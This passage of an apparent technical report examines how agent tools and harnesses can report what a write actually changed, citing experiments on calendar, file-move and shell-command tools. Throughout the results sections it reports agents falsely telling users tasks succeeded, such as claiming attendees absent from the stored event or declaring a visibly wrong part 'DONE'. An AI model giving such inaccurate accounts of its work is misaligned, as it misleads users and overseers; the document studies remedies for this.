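If a tool returns the resolved target, meaning the record it actually changed, the agent can notice that it picked the wrong one. A count of changed records can't show this. Returning the same customer number the agent sent, such as 4171, doesn't tell the agent whose record it changed. But if the tool returns "Maria Lopez, Lisbon" from the record itself, an agent that was supposed to update Mario Lopes can see its mistake.

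A tool can find ignored and altered inputs by comparing each requested value with the stored one. Some mismatches will be harmless, so the tool should show both values and let the model judge.

A tool can return an undo handle, such as the path of a backup file or the number of an earlier version, which limits the damage from a false belief but doesn't correct it. The Model Context Protocol specification gives advice for handles that connect one call to the next, such as a shopping basket's identifier. It advises the server to state in the tool's description how long the handle lasts, and to return a clear error once it has expired. Undo handles need both the stated lifetime and the error. They can't undo an email that has already been sent, and restoring an old version can erase someone else's later edits.

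### A move tool

Suppose a tool works like `mv` and runs in the folder `/work`. An agent asks it to move `q1.txt` to `reports`. If the tool echoes its arguments, it returns the same line in three different situations.

| What `reports` was | Old reply | New reply |
|---|---|---|
| A folder | `Successfully moved q1.txt to reports` | `{"result": "moved into folder", "path": "/work/reports/q1.txt", "replaced": null}` |
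| Nothing | `Successfully moved q1.txt to reports` | `{"result": "renamed", "path": "/work/reports", "replaced": null}` |
| A file | `Successfully moved q1.txt to reports` | `{"result": "renamed", "path": "/work/reports", "replaced": {"bytes": 18204, "backup": "/work/.backup/reports.1"}}` |

The `result` field keeps the agent from believing that `reports` is a folder with `q1.txt` inside it when `reports` is now the file itself. The full path keeps the agent from being wrong about where the file went. The `replaced` field shows that the move destroyed something, and the `backup` field shows that the old file can be recovered.

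This tool would have stopped the accident in which an agent moves three files, one at a time, to a folder `project` that doesn't exist. After the first move, the tool would reply "renamed" with the path `/work/project`, before the agent had lost anything. If the agent missed that, the reply to the second move would show that the move had replaced a file, and the backup of that file would still be there.

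If the moves in the Gemini CLI incident had returned full paths, the agent would have known where the files were and had no reason to tell Gupta that his data was lost.

To produce such a reply, the tool turns both names into full paths and checks what is at the destination. After the move, it checks that the file is at the new path and no longer at the old one. Another program could create a file at the destination in the brief interval between the first check and the move. The tool would then overwrite that file and report `"replaced": null`. On Linux, the tool can prevent this with the `RENAME_NOREPLACE` option of the system call `renameat2`, which makes the move fail if the destination exists.

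### A calendar update

Suppose the security review is already in the calendar for 1 pm, with Grace as its only participant. The user asks the agent to move it to 2 pm and add Erin. The agent sends the new time and puts both names in `attendees`, the field that the service has renamed to `guests`. The service changes the time, ignores the names and returns:

```json
{"accepted": true}
```

A better reply would be:

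```json
{
  "outcome": "changed",
  "event": "Security Review (evt_58)",
  "start": {
    "before": "2026-03-25T13:00-04:00",
    "after": "2026-03-25T14:00-04:00"
  },
  "guests": ["Grace"],
  "ignored_inputs": ["attendees"]
}
```

| Part of the reply | False belief it rules out |
|---|---|
| `event` | The agent changed the security review, when it changed another meeting |
| `start`, with its offset from universal time | The meeting is at 2 pm for the user, when the service stored 2 pm in another time zone |
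| `guests` | Erin is on the event |
| `ignored_inputs` | The service used the `attendees` field |

The stored list also gives the model the field name that the service expects. Suppose the agent tries again to add Erin, this time with `"guests": ["Erin"]`. Many services treat a list in an update as a replacement for the whole list, so this call would remove Grace. The agent couldn't tell that from "OK", but it would be obvious from a reply that showed `["Grace"]` before the update and `["Erin"]` after.

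The reply still doesn't show whether Erin received an invitation, because sending an email is a separate step. If the service sends invitations later, the tool could add `"invitations": "queued"` to keep the agent from claiming that she has already received one.

### What the protocols provide

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated July 28, 2026 according to the project's blog, lets a tool result contain text, images, audio, or links to files and other resources. A write tool can return a link to the record it changed, much as a 201 reply gives an address, or it can include the stored file itself with the time it was last modified.

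A tool can also return structured data, which its developer can describe in an output schema. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists looser rules for both since July, so that structured data can now be any JSON value. This schema would oblige the calendar tool to report the participants and any ignored inputs:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "outcome": {"enum": ["changed", "unchanged", "unknown"]},
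    "guests": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "ignored_inputs": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "required": ["outcome", "guests", "ignored_inputs"]
}
```

Because the schema requires `ignored_inputs`, the tool must return an empty list when it has used every field. If the field were optional, a missing list could mean either that the tool used everything or that it never checked. Clients should check results against the schema, but this only confirms that a result has the right form. A tool that copied the names from the request into `guests` would pass, and so would a tool that returned only `accepted` if its schema required nothing else.

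The specification recommends that servers repeat structured data as text for older clients. If the harness passes both copies to the model, the reply takes twice the space. One of the specification's examples instead pairs a list of users with a short sentence, "Found 2 users", followed by their names and addresses. This saves space, but some harnesses may show the model only the text, so the sentence has to include any warnings.

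Two of MCP's status fields are easy to misread. `isError` marks a failed call, and since July every result also has a `resultType`, which is `complete` unless the server needs more input. `complete` means that the exchange between client and server is finished, whether or not the action succeeded. The specification's sample error has both `"resultType": "complete"` and `"isError": true`. A harness that showed the model only `resultType` would turn this failure into another vague success message.

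The other value of `resultType`, `input_required`, lets a tool ask for confirmation before a write, such as overwriting a file. By contrast, many shell commands skip the action and return 0 when nobody answers their confirmation prompt. For slow actions, an official extension lets a server return a task handle that the client can use later to check whether the action has finished.

The main function-calling interfaces are simpler. Google Cloud takes a JSON object as the function's result, and OpenAI has a separate format for its Agents API, which runs agents on OpenAI's servers.

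| Interface | Result | How it marks an error |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Text, media, links or structured data | `isError: true` |
| Anthropic | Text, images, documents or search results, or nothing | `is_error: true` |
| OpenAI function calling | Usually a string in any format | However the developer chooses, in the same string |
| OpenAI Agents API | A string or a list of content items | `success: false` and a message |
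| Google Cloud | A JSON object, with an optional `output` key | An optional `error` key |

None of these has a standard field for what a write changed. A success-or-error flag also fits the calendar update badly, because the service changed the time but ignored the participants. The developer has to pick one value and explain the rest in the output. In OpenAI's function-calling guide, a function definition has a schema for its arguments but none for its result, so the guide tells developers to describe in words what the output represents.

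### Hints before the call

Since March 2025, the definition of an MCP tool can include four hints about the tool's behaviour, which are easy to mistake for an effect report. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether it is idempotent (repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect), and whether it reaches outside systems. A client should assume that a tool without hints can write, can destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and does reach outside systems.

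These hints describe the tool in advance and do not change between calls. The move tool should have `destructiveHint: true` because it can overwrite a file, and a client can use that hint to ask the user for permission first. All three moves in the earlier table have the same hint, but only one destroyed anything. The agent can learn which one only from `replaced` in the reply to that call. Similarly, a calendar tool with an accurate `destructiveHint: false` can still create an event with no attendees.

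The hints may also be wrong. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), on the Model Context Protocol blog, explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore distrust hints unless they have reason to trust the server. Many servers publish no hints at all, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. An effect report can be false too, since a server that lies about its tools has little reason to be honest about their results.

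The Model Context Protocol (MCP) may eventually add annotations to individual tool replies. In April 2026, its *Tool Annotations Charter* listed this as an open question for a group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. It isn't clear that these annotations would describe a tool's effects, since most of the proposals before the group concern security matters such as trust and data sensitivity.

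### The case for short replies

Every added field uses some of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's September 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to return only "high signal" information. It recommends fields such as a name or file type over technical ones such as a long random identifier. Anthropic found that replacing such identifiers with readable names made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks, though the guide gives no figures.

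The guide suggests letting the agent choose between a concise and a detailed format. In its example, a tool that reads Slack messages uses 206 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for the detailed reply and 72 for the concise one. If an agent makes 50 such calls, one per step, the detailed format adds 134 tokens per reply, or 6,700 in total. Because the model processes the whole conversation again at each step, the run uses about 171,000 extra input tokens. Caching greatly reduces the price of repeated text but doesn't make it free. Extra material can also make a model perform worse, which Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) calls "context rot".

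This argument is strongest for reads. A search can return thousands of rows, and Claude Code limits a tool's reply to 25,000 tokens by default. The reply to a single-record write rarely needs more than a hundred or so tokens, and they are worth using if they show the agent that Erin isn't on the event.

A short return value can also leave out information the agent needs for its next step. The concise Slack reply omits the identifiers the agent needs to fetch a thread's replies. After a write, the agent needs the record's identifier to read the record back or undo the change. "Security Review (evt_58)" includes that identifier and uses a few more tokens than the title alone. Anthropic's current *Define tools* documentation also recommends meaningful, stable identifiers.

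Letting the agent choose the format is riskier for writes because it has to choose before the call, when it doesn't know whether anything will go wrong. A concise format that omits ignored inputs or overwritten files would hide them from agents that expect no trouble, so both formats should include them.

A short difference can satisfy both aims if the developer chooses its contents carefully. An ordinary difference for the calendar update would be "start: 1 pm → 2 pm", which looks like a success because it lists only what changed. The tool should also include every field that the agent asked to change, whether or not it did:

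`Security Review (evt_58): start 1 pm → 2 pm New York time; guests unchanged (Grace); ignored: attendees`

This takes roughly 30 tokens, even if the full record has forty fields. It wouldn't show an existing mistake in a field the agent didn't change, such as a wrong room, so the agent still needs a read tool for the complete record.

A tool can describe a bulk change with counts and exceptions. "411 archived, 3 already archived, 1 failed: Budget 2027 is locked" is more useful than 415 records, and much shorter. The outcome should come first, because a harness that shortens long output may cut off the end.

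Anthropic also recommends merging related tools. Instead of separate tools for listing people, listing events and creating an event, a developer could offer one that finds a free time and schedules the meeting. This saves calls and context, but the single reply has to cover several effects. If the tool creates the event but can't book the room, a reply of "success" leaves out more than it would from a tool that did only one thing.

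### Rejecting bad input

A tool that refuses a faulty request has less to explain afterwards. If the calendar service had rejected `attendees`, it would have created no incomplete event, and the agent could have corrected the call. The error message should include the remedy and whether anything changed:

`Unknown field "attendees". Use "guests" for participants. The event was not changed.`

The last sentence matters because an error doesn't always mean that a write failed, as in the case of the agent that paid a coworker twice on Venmo. The tool can guarantee that the sentence is true only if it checks all the input before it changes anything.

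Anthropic's earlier documentation page on tool calls similarly recommends returning a message like "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." instead of "failed". The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. Clients should show execution errors to the model, but they may leave out protocol errors. A developer who wants the model to fix a bad date should therefore return the explanation as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true.

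OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a strict mode, which forces the model's arguments to follow the tool's schema. OpenAI recommends always using it. Strict mode prevents missing fields and values of the wrong type, but it can't help if the schema is out of date. If the schema still lists `attendees`, strict mode makes the model write `attendees`, and the service ignores it as before. Only a check against the service's current rules would catch the renamed field.

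Developers can also design the arguments so that a bad request is impossible. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a light switch with separate `on` and `off` arguments, which lets a model set both to true. The move tool has a similar flaw, because `destination` can mean a folder or a new name. Separate tools for moving and renaming files would remove that ambiguity, much as the `-t` and `-T` options do for `mv`.

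Rejection can't replace an effect report, because many harmful requests are valid. A service would normally accept an update to the wrong customer, or a guest list that leaves out Grace. Rejection also adds work when the service could have done something sensible with the input. The logging service with the 90-day limit could reject a request for a year, but the agent would then have to make a second call. If the service instead stores 90 days and reports the change, the agent can tell the user straight away. This second design seems better for a setting that is easy to reverse, but rejection is safer for a payment.

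### Showing agents sample replies

Agents might also do better if they learned beforehand what a tool normally returns. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) let a model try out its tools before starting any tasks, using a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. They had in mind an agent that has never used a particular file service. The documentation lists `open(path)` and `read(handle)` but doesn't show what a handle looks like, so the agent passes `read` a file name and fails, and it can repeat the mistake in every new task.

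In this method, the model plans its own experiments from the documentation, and the software saves each call with the raw reply. During a task, the agent receives up to three excerpts from these replies at each step, with a total limit of 1,800 characters and a warning that the values come from the sandbox. The agent still has to get real identifiers from the live service.

On 800 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the method raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%, or 64 more tasks. It used 1.09 times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling, including a share of the 8.18 million tokens spent on the experiments. The strongest of the five alternatives tested needed at least twice as many tokens as ordinary calling. The gain was smaller in later tests, averaging 6.29 percentage points over three repeated comparisons with a new set of sample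 replies and 6.17 points on 400 new tasks written after the main study.

In the tasks that the method rescued, the agent's arguments met more of the task's requirements than before. This fits the idea that samples help a model make correct calls, which prevents some bad writes. For example, a sample from the calendar's read tool would show the model that events have a field called `guests`. But the collection of samples doesn't change after the experiments. If the service had renamed the field from `attendees` to `guests` after that, the sample would still show `attendees` and make the mistake more likely.

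Samples can't show what a live call did. If a write tool always returns `{"accepted": true}`, a sample will show only that this is its usual reply. The model may well discover in the sandbox that the service drops an unknown field, and the method saves a short description of the observed effects. But the software uses that description only to search for relevant samples, and gives the agent just the raw reply. It also leaves errors, empty replies and plain text out of the samples, so the agents in Roig's benchmark that mistook "no output" for a broken Python tool would never have seen a sample showing that the message was normal.

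## Do agents do better when a write returns the stored result?

Agents did better in the one experiment that tested this directly. When Xu and colleagues changed their test services so that every write returned the stored record, the success rate rose from 45% to 79%. In most of the remaining failures, the agent received a wrong record and reported success anyway.

### Services that change without notice

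Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. The calendar event that lost its participants came from one run of this experiment. Most of the results come from five changes.

| Detail | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Field for participants | `attendees` | `guests` |
| Field for an event's length | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` |
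| Priority names | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` |
| Priority numbers | 1 is the highest | 4 is the highest |
| Weekday numbers | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday |

A request formatted for the wrong version gets the same `{"accepted": true}` as a correct one. The service ignores unknown fields and discards unknown values. It interprets numbers by their current meaning, so a task meant to have the highest priority can end up with the lowest. The agent could check the stored state with read tools, which show it in plain words ("Highest", "Tuesday"), and could search the current documentation with another tool.

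Agents first completed a similar task, such as scheduling a different event, and then did the final task in the same conversation. The service switched versions between the two tasks for some agents and stayed the same for others. A comparison group did only the final task. A program then checked whether the stored state matched the request. The experiment covered more than 12,000 runs with six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash.

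When the documentation was complete, agents whose service hadn't changed always succeeded, and agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of change. Agents whose service had changed succeeded in only 26% to 49% of runs. They copied their earlier call, sometimes even though the tool definition listed the new field. One GLM run noticed that `duration_minutes` was no longer in the definition but used it anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before.

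In 347 of the 348 failed runs after a switch, the agent told its user that the task was done. MiniMax-M3, for example, reported a security review "with Paul and Maya as attendees" when the stored event had no participants. Xu and colleagues identified these reports by keywords, so the count may include a few cautious replies, but too few to affect the finding.

A bare acknowledgement does the most harm in this situation. The same call worked a few minutes earlier, so the agent has good reason to trust it, and the reply contains nothing that would make the agent stop.

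### Comparing the remedies

Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents whose experience was out of date. In one, the reply to every write included the record as the read tools would return it, for example with `"participants": []`. In another, they instructed the agent to read back the stored state before reporting completion, confirm every requested detail, and correct anything that didn't match.

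| Remedy | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's message | 99% | 3.7 |
| Current documentation in the user's message | 99% | 2.9 |
| Stored record in every write reply | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 |

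The researchers ran the stored-record test later and repeated the "none" condition alongside it, which gave the 45% baseline.

Neither announcing the update nor adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, helped much. Agents followed the instruction in the earlier task, where 98% searched the documentation, but only 4% searched again before the final write. Putting the same sentence in the user's message made every agent search.

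Attaching the documentation to the request gave the best result with the fewest calls. But it works by preventing the wrong call, so the documentation must be current and contain the answer. The stored record and the read-back work after the call, and can expose a mistake that the documentation doesn't cover.

The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with the read-back instruction than with the stored record, but agents made 1.9 more calls per task. Total calls divided by successful tasks was about 5.8 with the stored record, 7.1 with the read-back instruction and 8.7 with neither.

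Returning the stored record also added no calls when the service hadn't changed. Agents that received the record succeeded every time, and only 11% of them made a separate read-back. They used 2.7 calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents that received the bare reply. Xu and colleagues didn't test the read-back instruction on an unchanged service, but it would presumably add at least one call to most tasks.

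### Agents that received the wrong record and stopped

When every reply included the stored record, 77 of 360 runs still failed. In 59 of those 77, the agent received a record showing that the stored state was wrong but did not write again.

A rough estimate from the published rates is that agents corrected about a third of their wrong first writes with the bare reply, three quarters with the stored record, and nine in ten with the read-back instruction. Most of the improvement therefore came from supplying the information, and the rest came from the instruction.

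The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of information from the effect of attention, because the agents told to read the record back were also told to compare it with the request and fix any difference. A fairer test would include the stored record in the reply and instruct the agent to compare it with the request. That combination might match the read-back's success rate with fewer calls, but Xu and colleagues didn't try it.

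The balance between the two problems differs between models.

| Model | No remedy | Stored record | Read-back instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62% | 97% | 98% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30% | 57% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 98% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 43% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inkling | 36% | 77% | 98% |

DeepSeek failed almost entirely because it lacked information. It never read the record back in the main test, but it nearly always corrected its call when the write returned the record. Qwen gained nothing because it already read the record back after every write. MiniMax and Muse account for about 60 of the 77 failures, and they often still failed when the write returned the record.

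One possible reason is that the reply still began with `"accepted": true`, and an empty list further on is easy to miss. If the reply named the ignored fields, the model wouldn't have to compare the stored record with what it sent. Nobody seems to have tested whether models respond better to that than to the full record.

An agent can even describe the problem and still declare success. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) studied agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. After each attempt, the harness returns measurements of the part but no pass/fail verdict. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing (a hollow cylinder) with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm, and the measurements showed this. The agent's final message noted that the hole was half the required length, and ended with "DONE".

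That study also tested whether the timing of the evidence matters. Under a looser rule, an agent could submit new code and declare the part finished in the same message, before seeing any measurements of the part. Under a stricter rule, the harness didn't accept the claim until the agent had received the measurements. The feedback was otherwise identical. The share of completion claims that were correct rose from 68% to 96% under the stricter rule. The number of valid-looking but wrong parts that agents declared finished fell from 14 to 5 out of 156, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For two of the four models, the runs under the two rules were three months apart, so the models' hosting may also have changed.

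Xu and colleagues also got agents to check their writes by replacing the agent's own earlier task with a pre-written history that included a read-back after the write. With this history, 84% of agents read back in the final task and 88% succeeded, compared with 17% and 58% when the history left out the read-back. The agents seem to copy the checking habit along with the call, so one example in the conversation can work nearly as well as an explicit instruction.

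### When the documentation lacks the answer

In another set of tests, the documentation said, for instance, that priority is a number from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. The earlier request had told the agent what the numbers meant at that time. Real interfaces can be just as confusing. Xu and colleagues found that in Todoist's API reference and two MCP servers for Todoist, 1 is the highest priority in some places and 4 is in others.

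| Situation | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier task | 63% | 5.1 |
| Service unchanged | 100% | 3.1 |
| Service changed, no remedy | 23% | 4.8 |
| Service changed, instruction to read the documentation | 25% | 5.1 |
| Service changed, instruction to read back and correct | 69% | 10.6 |

Every agent told to search the documentation did so, but the answer wasn't there. The read-back instruction helped because the stored state shows what a number means even when the documentation doesn't. If an agent sends priority 1 and reads back "Lowest", it can work out that the scale now runs the other way.

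Instructing agents to read back what they wrote takes many calls, since the agent has to write, read, and write again. Success also depends heavily on the model, with Qwen succeeding in 96% of runs and Muse in only 21%. Agents with no remedy reported 405 of their 438 failures as done, and told the user in only 12 that the write hadn't taken effect.

Xu and colleagues tested returning stored records only with complete documentation. Returning them would probably also help when documentation is incomplete, and could save calls, because the agent would see the result of each attempt without a separate read. But the models that ignored a wrong record when they could have found the answer with one search might do no better when they had to find it by trial and error.

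### Results in the reply or in a file

Some tools save a long result to a file and return only a pointer, which keeps the conversation short but means the agent has to open the file. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, measured the drawbacks of this approach. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. In one version, the tool returned the simulator's report, shortened if it was very long. In the other, it returned a table of contents, and the agent had to open the sections it wanted.

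GPT-5.1's accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when it had to open the report than when the reply included it. In a stricter comparison for GPT-5.2, the researchers took runs that had just completed their first successful simulation and continued each one with and without the report in the reply, so that only the delivery of the report differed. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the reply and 61.8% without it. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable loss of accuracy when they had to open the report.

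The agents that lost accuracy often never opened the report. Agents could also have the simulator write selected values to a separate file, and the three GPT models relied on these files, leaving the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. These files contained the same values as the report, but with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated this to 2.750 instead of rounding it, so its answer was wrong.

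Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source did. They then skipped the report in fewer than 2% of runs, and when they saw the correct value, they chose the right answer about 99% of the time. Including in the reply every report that would fit had a similar effect.

These were reports on calculations, not replies to writes, and the errors mattered only because the answer options differed in the last digit. But an agent that has just made a write is in a similar position, because it can rely on its own request. MiniMax's sentence about Paul and Maya repeats what it had requested, not what the calendar stored. When Xu and colleagues let the agent decide whether to read back the stored result, it did so in only 30% of runs.

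This fits the finding that agents did better when told to read the record back than when the reply included the stored record. An agent often skips an optional fetch, so it does better when the result arrives automatically, and better still when it is also told to compare the result with the request. The stored record after a write is usually short, so there is rarely a good reason to make the agent fetch it.

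### Edit commands for coding agents

The idea of showing an agent the result of its write goes back at least to Yang and colleagues' SWE-agent in 2024. They described file edits through ordinary shell commands as "silent operations" that could confuse a model. Their edit command displayed the revised lines and checked the code. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the command discarded the edit and showed the agent what was wrong.

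They tested the command with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

| How the agent edited files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Shell commands | 10.3% |
| Edit command that shows the result | 15.0% |
| Edit command that shows the result and rejects faulty code | 18.0% |

The gain from 10.3% to 15.0% can't all be due to feedback, because the command also made it much easier to change several lines at once. The researchers didn't test the command without the display. The further gain to 18.0% isolates the effect of the code check, but it amounts to nine tasks, so chance may explain part of it.

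The same study found that showing agents more of a file could make them less successful. Agents solved 18.0% of tasks when the file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, 14.3% with 30 lines and 12.7% with the whole file. A write tool that returned a huge record might also lower their success rate.

Models have since become much better at working in a plain shell. SWE-bench now compares language models in a minimal setup with only Bash. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with Bash alone and with file tools that automatically check edited Python code.

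| Model | Bash only | With file tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 45.4% | 68.6% |

The largest Nemotron model did better without the tools, at about half the cost. The smallest did much worse without them, but partly because it kept calling tools that weren't available. Like SWE-agent's command, the file tools changed several things at once. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, removing an edit command designed around the structure of code lowered success by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for GPT-5-mini.

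Better edit tools can help agents without giving more informative feedback. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six tool designs over 11,700 runs and found that agents solved a similar share of tasks with all of them. However, simple tools for viewing and editing files made agents more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the estimated chance of solving a task nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. Yet in the paper's example, the edit tool returns only an acknowledgement, "Replaced old with new". The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to fewer malformed commands and broken edits.

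Mistakes after a silent write are also easier to catch in coding, because an agent can open the file or run the tests, and a bad edit often causes an error soon afterwards. A calendar event saved without its participants causes no error, so the omission may go unnoticed until the meeting starts.

### How much would this help in ordinary use?

A separate experiment supports the main finding, though it measured what agents claimed, not whether they repaired the mistake. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested agents with some tools that reported success when the requested change hadn't happened and others that reported failure when it had. Giving agents evidence of the actual state reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs. When a tool had completed only part of an action but reported having done more, the reduction was 51.9 points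 over 27 pairs.

The benefit again depended on the model, at 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence but was already cautious enough to avoid the false claims. A cautious report is better than a false one, but the user may still have to find out what happened.

Both experiments used small artificial services in which the researchers deliberately caused the failures they studied. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, tasks were short, only one detail changed at a time, and the records were small enough that a missing participant was easy to find, whereas a real customer record might have forty fields. The six models were mostly small and inexpensive, and stronger models may check more often on their own. Xu and colleagues also didn't test a reply that lists only what changed, or a service that rejects unknown fields.

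The 34-point improvement also comes from an experiment in which agents were very likely to make a mistake. More than 80% of their first writes used the old form, while silent errors should be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 writes go wrong without an error message, and that agents correct them at the rates estimated from this experiment. Agents would leave about 14 uncorrected if they received a bare acknowledgement, and about 5 if they received the stored record. The other 980 replies would be longer for no benefit, but if the record is small, avoiding nine unnoticed mistakes is worth the extra length.

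## What can the harness report when the tool does not?

The harness is easier to change than `mv`, `docker` and thousands of web services, which nobody is going to rewrite to suit language models. Every tool call passes through the harness, and it can detect things that a command never prints, such as whether a process is still waiting or which files changed. One improvement to a harness also covers every command its agents run.

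Many harnesses make little use of this position. Fan and colleagues gave their models a shell tool whose description warns that it "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and recommends running `git status` to find out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints, which let a user restore earlier versions of files, don't track changes made by shell commands. The coding agent Cline does save a snapshot of the project whenever it edits a file or runs a command, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. Cline could use these snapshots to report on every command, but the page describes them as a way to undo changes.

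A harness should also report its own failures. On Windows, some harnesses alter a command on its way to the program. Yang and colleagues built INTACT to fix this. It passes the command through a channel that delivers it unchanged, such as a file that the shell reads. If no such channel exists, INTACT refuses the call and returns a message about what it didn't run and why. For example, the older Windows command prompt stops reading at the first line break, so INTACT refuses multi-line commands there. In the researchers' benchmark, it recovered 79.2% of the failures in which the harness had altered a command.

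### Reporting that a command is waiting

Commands that ask a question before acting are hard for a harness to handle. In the LITMUS tests, closing the input led to false returns, but most of the commands hung when it was left open. RECEIPT, the repair proposed by Yang and colleagues, keeps the input open but doesn't let the command hang for long.

1. RECEIPT leaves the command's input open and sends no reply, so a program with a question waits instead of choosing a default.
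2. Ten times a second, it reads from the operating system what each thread of the command is doing. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs, and one program can have several.) It records what the thread is waiting for and how much processor time it has used.
3. It looks for a thread that is waiting for the command's own input. If the thread is also waiting for something that another program could supply, such as data from a network connection, RECEIPT ignores it.
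4. If the wait lasts for a full second with no new output and almost no processor use, RECEIPT treats it as confirmed.
5. It then normally stops the command and sends the agent a report. The report names the program, quotes the last line of output as the question, and marks anything the command did earlier as unverified.

RECEIPT doesn't answer the question. The agent can rerun the command with an option that avoids the question, answer it, or decide not to go ahead.

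A harness can tell that a command is waiting for input more reliably by inspecting the process than by reading its output, because some questions never reach the output and a silent program may just be computing. RECEIPT reported 102 of the 120 LITMUS commands that had waited at a terminal, with a median delay of 1.1 seconds. Two methods that searched the output for questions found about two thirds of these commands. RECEIPT raised no false alarms on 119 commands that weren't waiting for input, while a rule that stops any command after one silent second stopped 82 of them.

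Of the 18 commands RECEIPT didn't report, 15 hadn't waited when it launched them. The other three were `npm` commands that drew a moving spinner while they waited, so their output never stopped. RECEIPT reported all 14 commands in this group that had given false returns with closed input, but only 5 of the 10 that had gone ahead without confirmation.

### What the report added in TRIPWIRE

TRIPWIRE tests whether agents benefit from this. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one detail: a command acts immediately in the control version but prompts for input first in the trap version. In one pair, the agent has to delete old logs, and `rm` is an alias for `rm -f` in the control version and `rm -i` in the trap version. A script hidden from the agent checks the final state.

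Five models attempted 15 traps three times each in the harness mini-SWE-agent, which gives 225 runs for each setup.

| Setup | Successes | False successes | Median time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Unattended terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| RECEIPT without its report | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| RECEIPT | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

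With RECEIPT, false successes fell from 15% of runs to 4%, and successes rose by almost as much. RECEIPT used 24% fewer tokens than an unattended terminal but about 80% more than closed input. Some of the extra tokens are unavoidable, because an agent that knows about a question has to deal with it.

The version without the report stops a waiting command in the same way but returns only the output so far and a one-line notice of the interruption. Keeping the input open and interrupting the command removed 14 false successes, and the report removed another 11. These two versions also connected the command's output differently, so the researchers repeated the comparison with identical connections. In that comparison, the report raised successes from 161 to 174 and cut false successes from 20 to 8.

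Two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, account for most of that gain, with 11 of the 13 extra successes and 10 of the 12 avoided false successes. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did equally well without the report. Three other models were run mainly to compare rankings, and the report didn't help those overall.

| Setup | Successes, three other models | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 66 | 33 |
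| RECEIPT without its report | 102 | 6 |
| RECEIPT | 94 | 9 |

Across all eight models, false successes fell from 67 with closed input to 26 with interruption alone, and to 18 with the report. Most of the benefit therefore came from stopping the program before it could choose a default. Even the one-line notice shows the agent that the command never finished, which exit status 0 does not show.

The five main models date from 2024, and the other three are about as old. Current models are much stronger and may need less help recognizing a question in the output of an interrupted command. But if the input is closed, a stronger model may still receive exit status 0 for an action the program skipped, so keeping the input open should remain useful.

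Telling the agent to verify its work helped much less than RECEIPT did. With closed input, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed 33 of 45 trap runs and falsely claimed success in 6. When it was told to verify the goal state before finishing, it completed 35 and falsely claimed success in 5. With RECEIPT, it completed 40 and falsely claimed success in 1.

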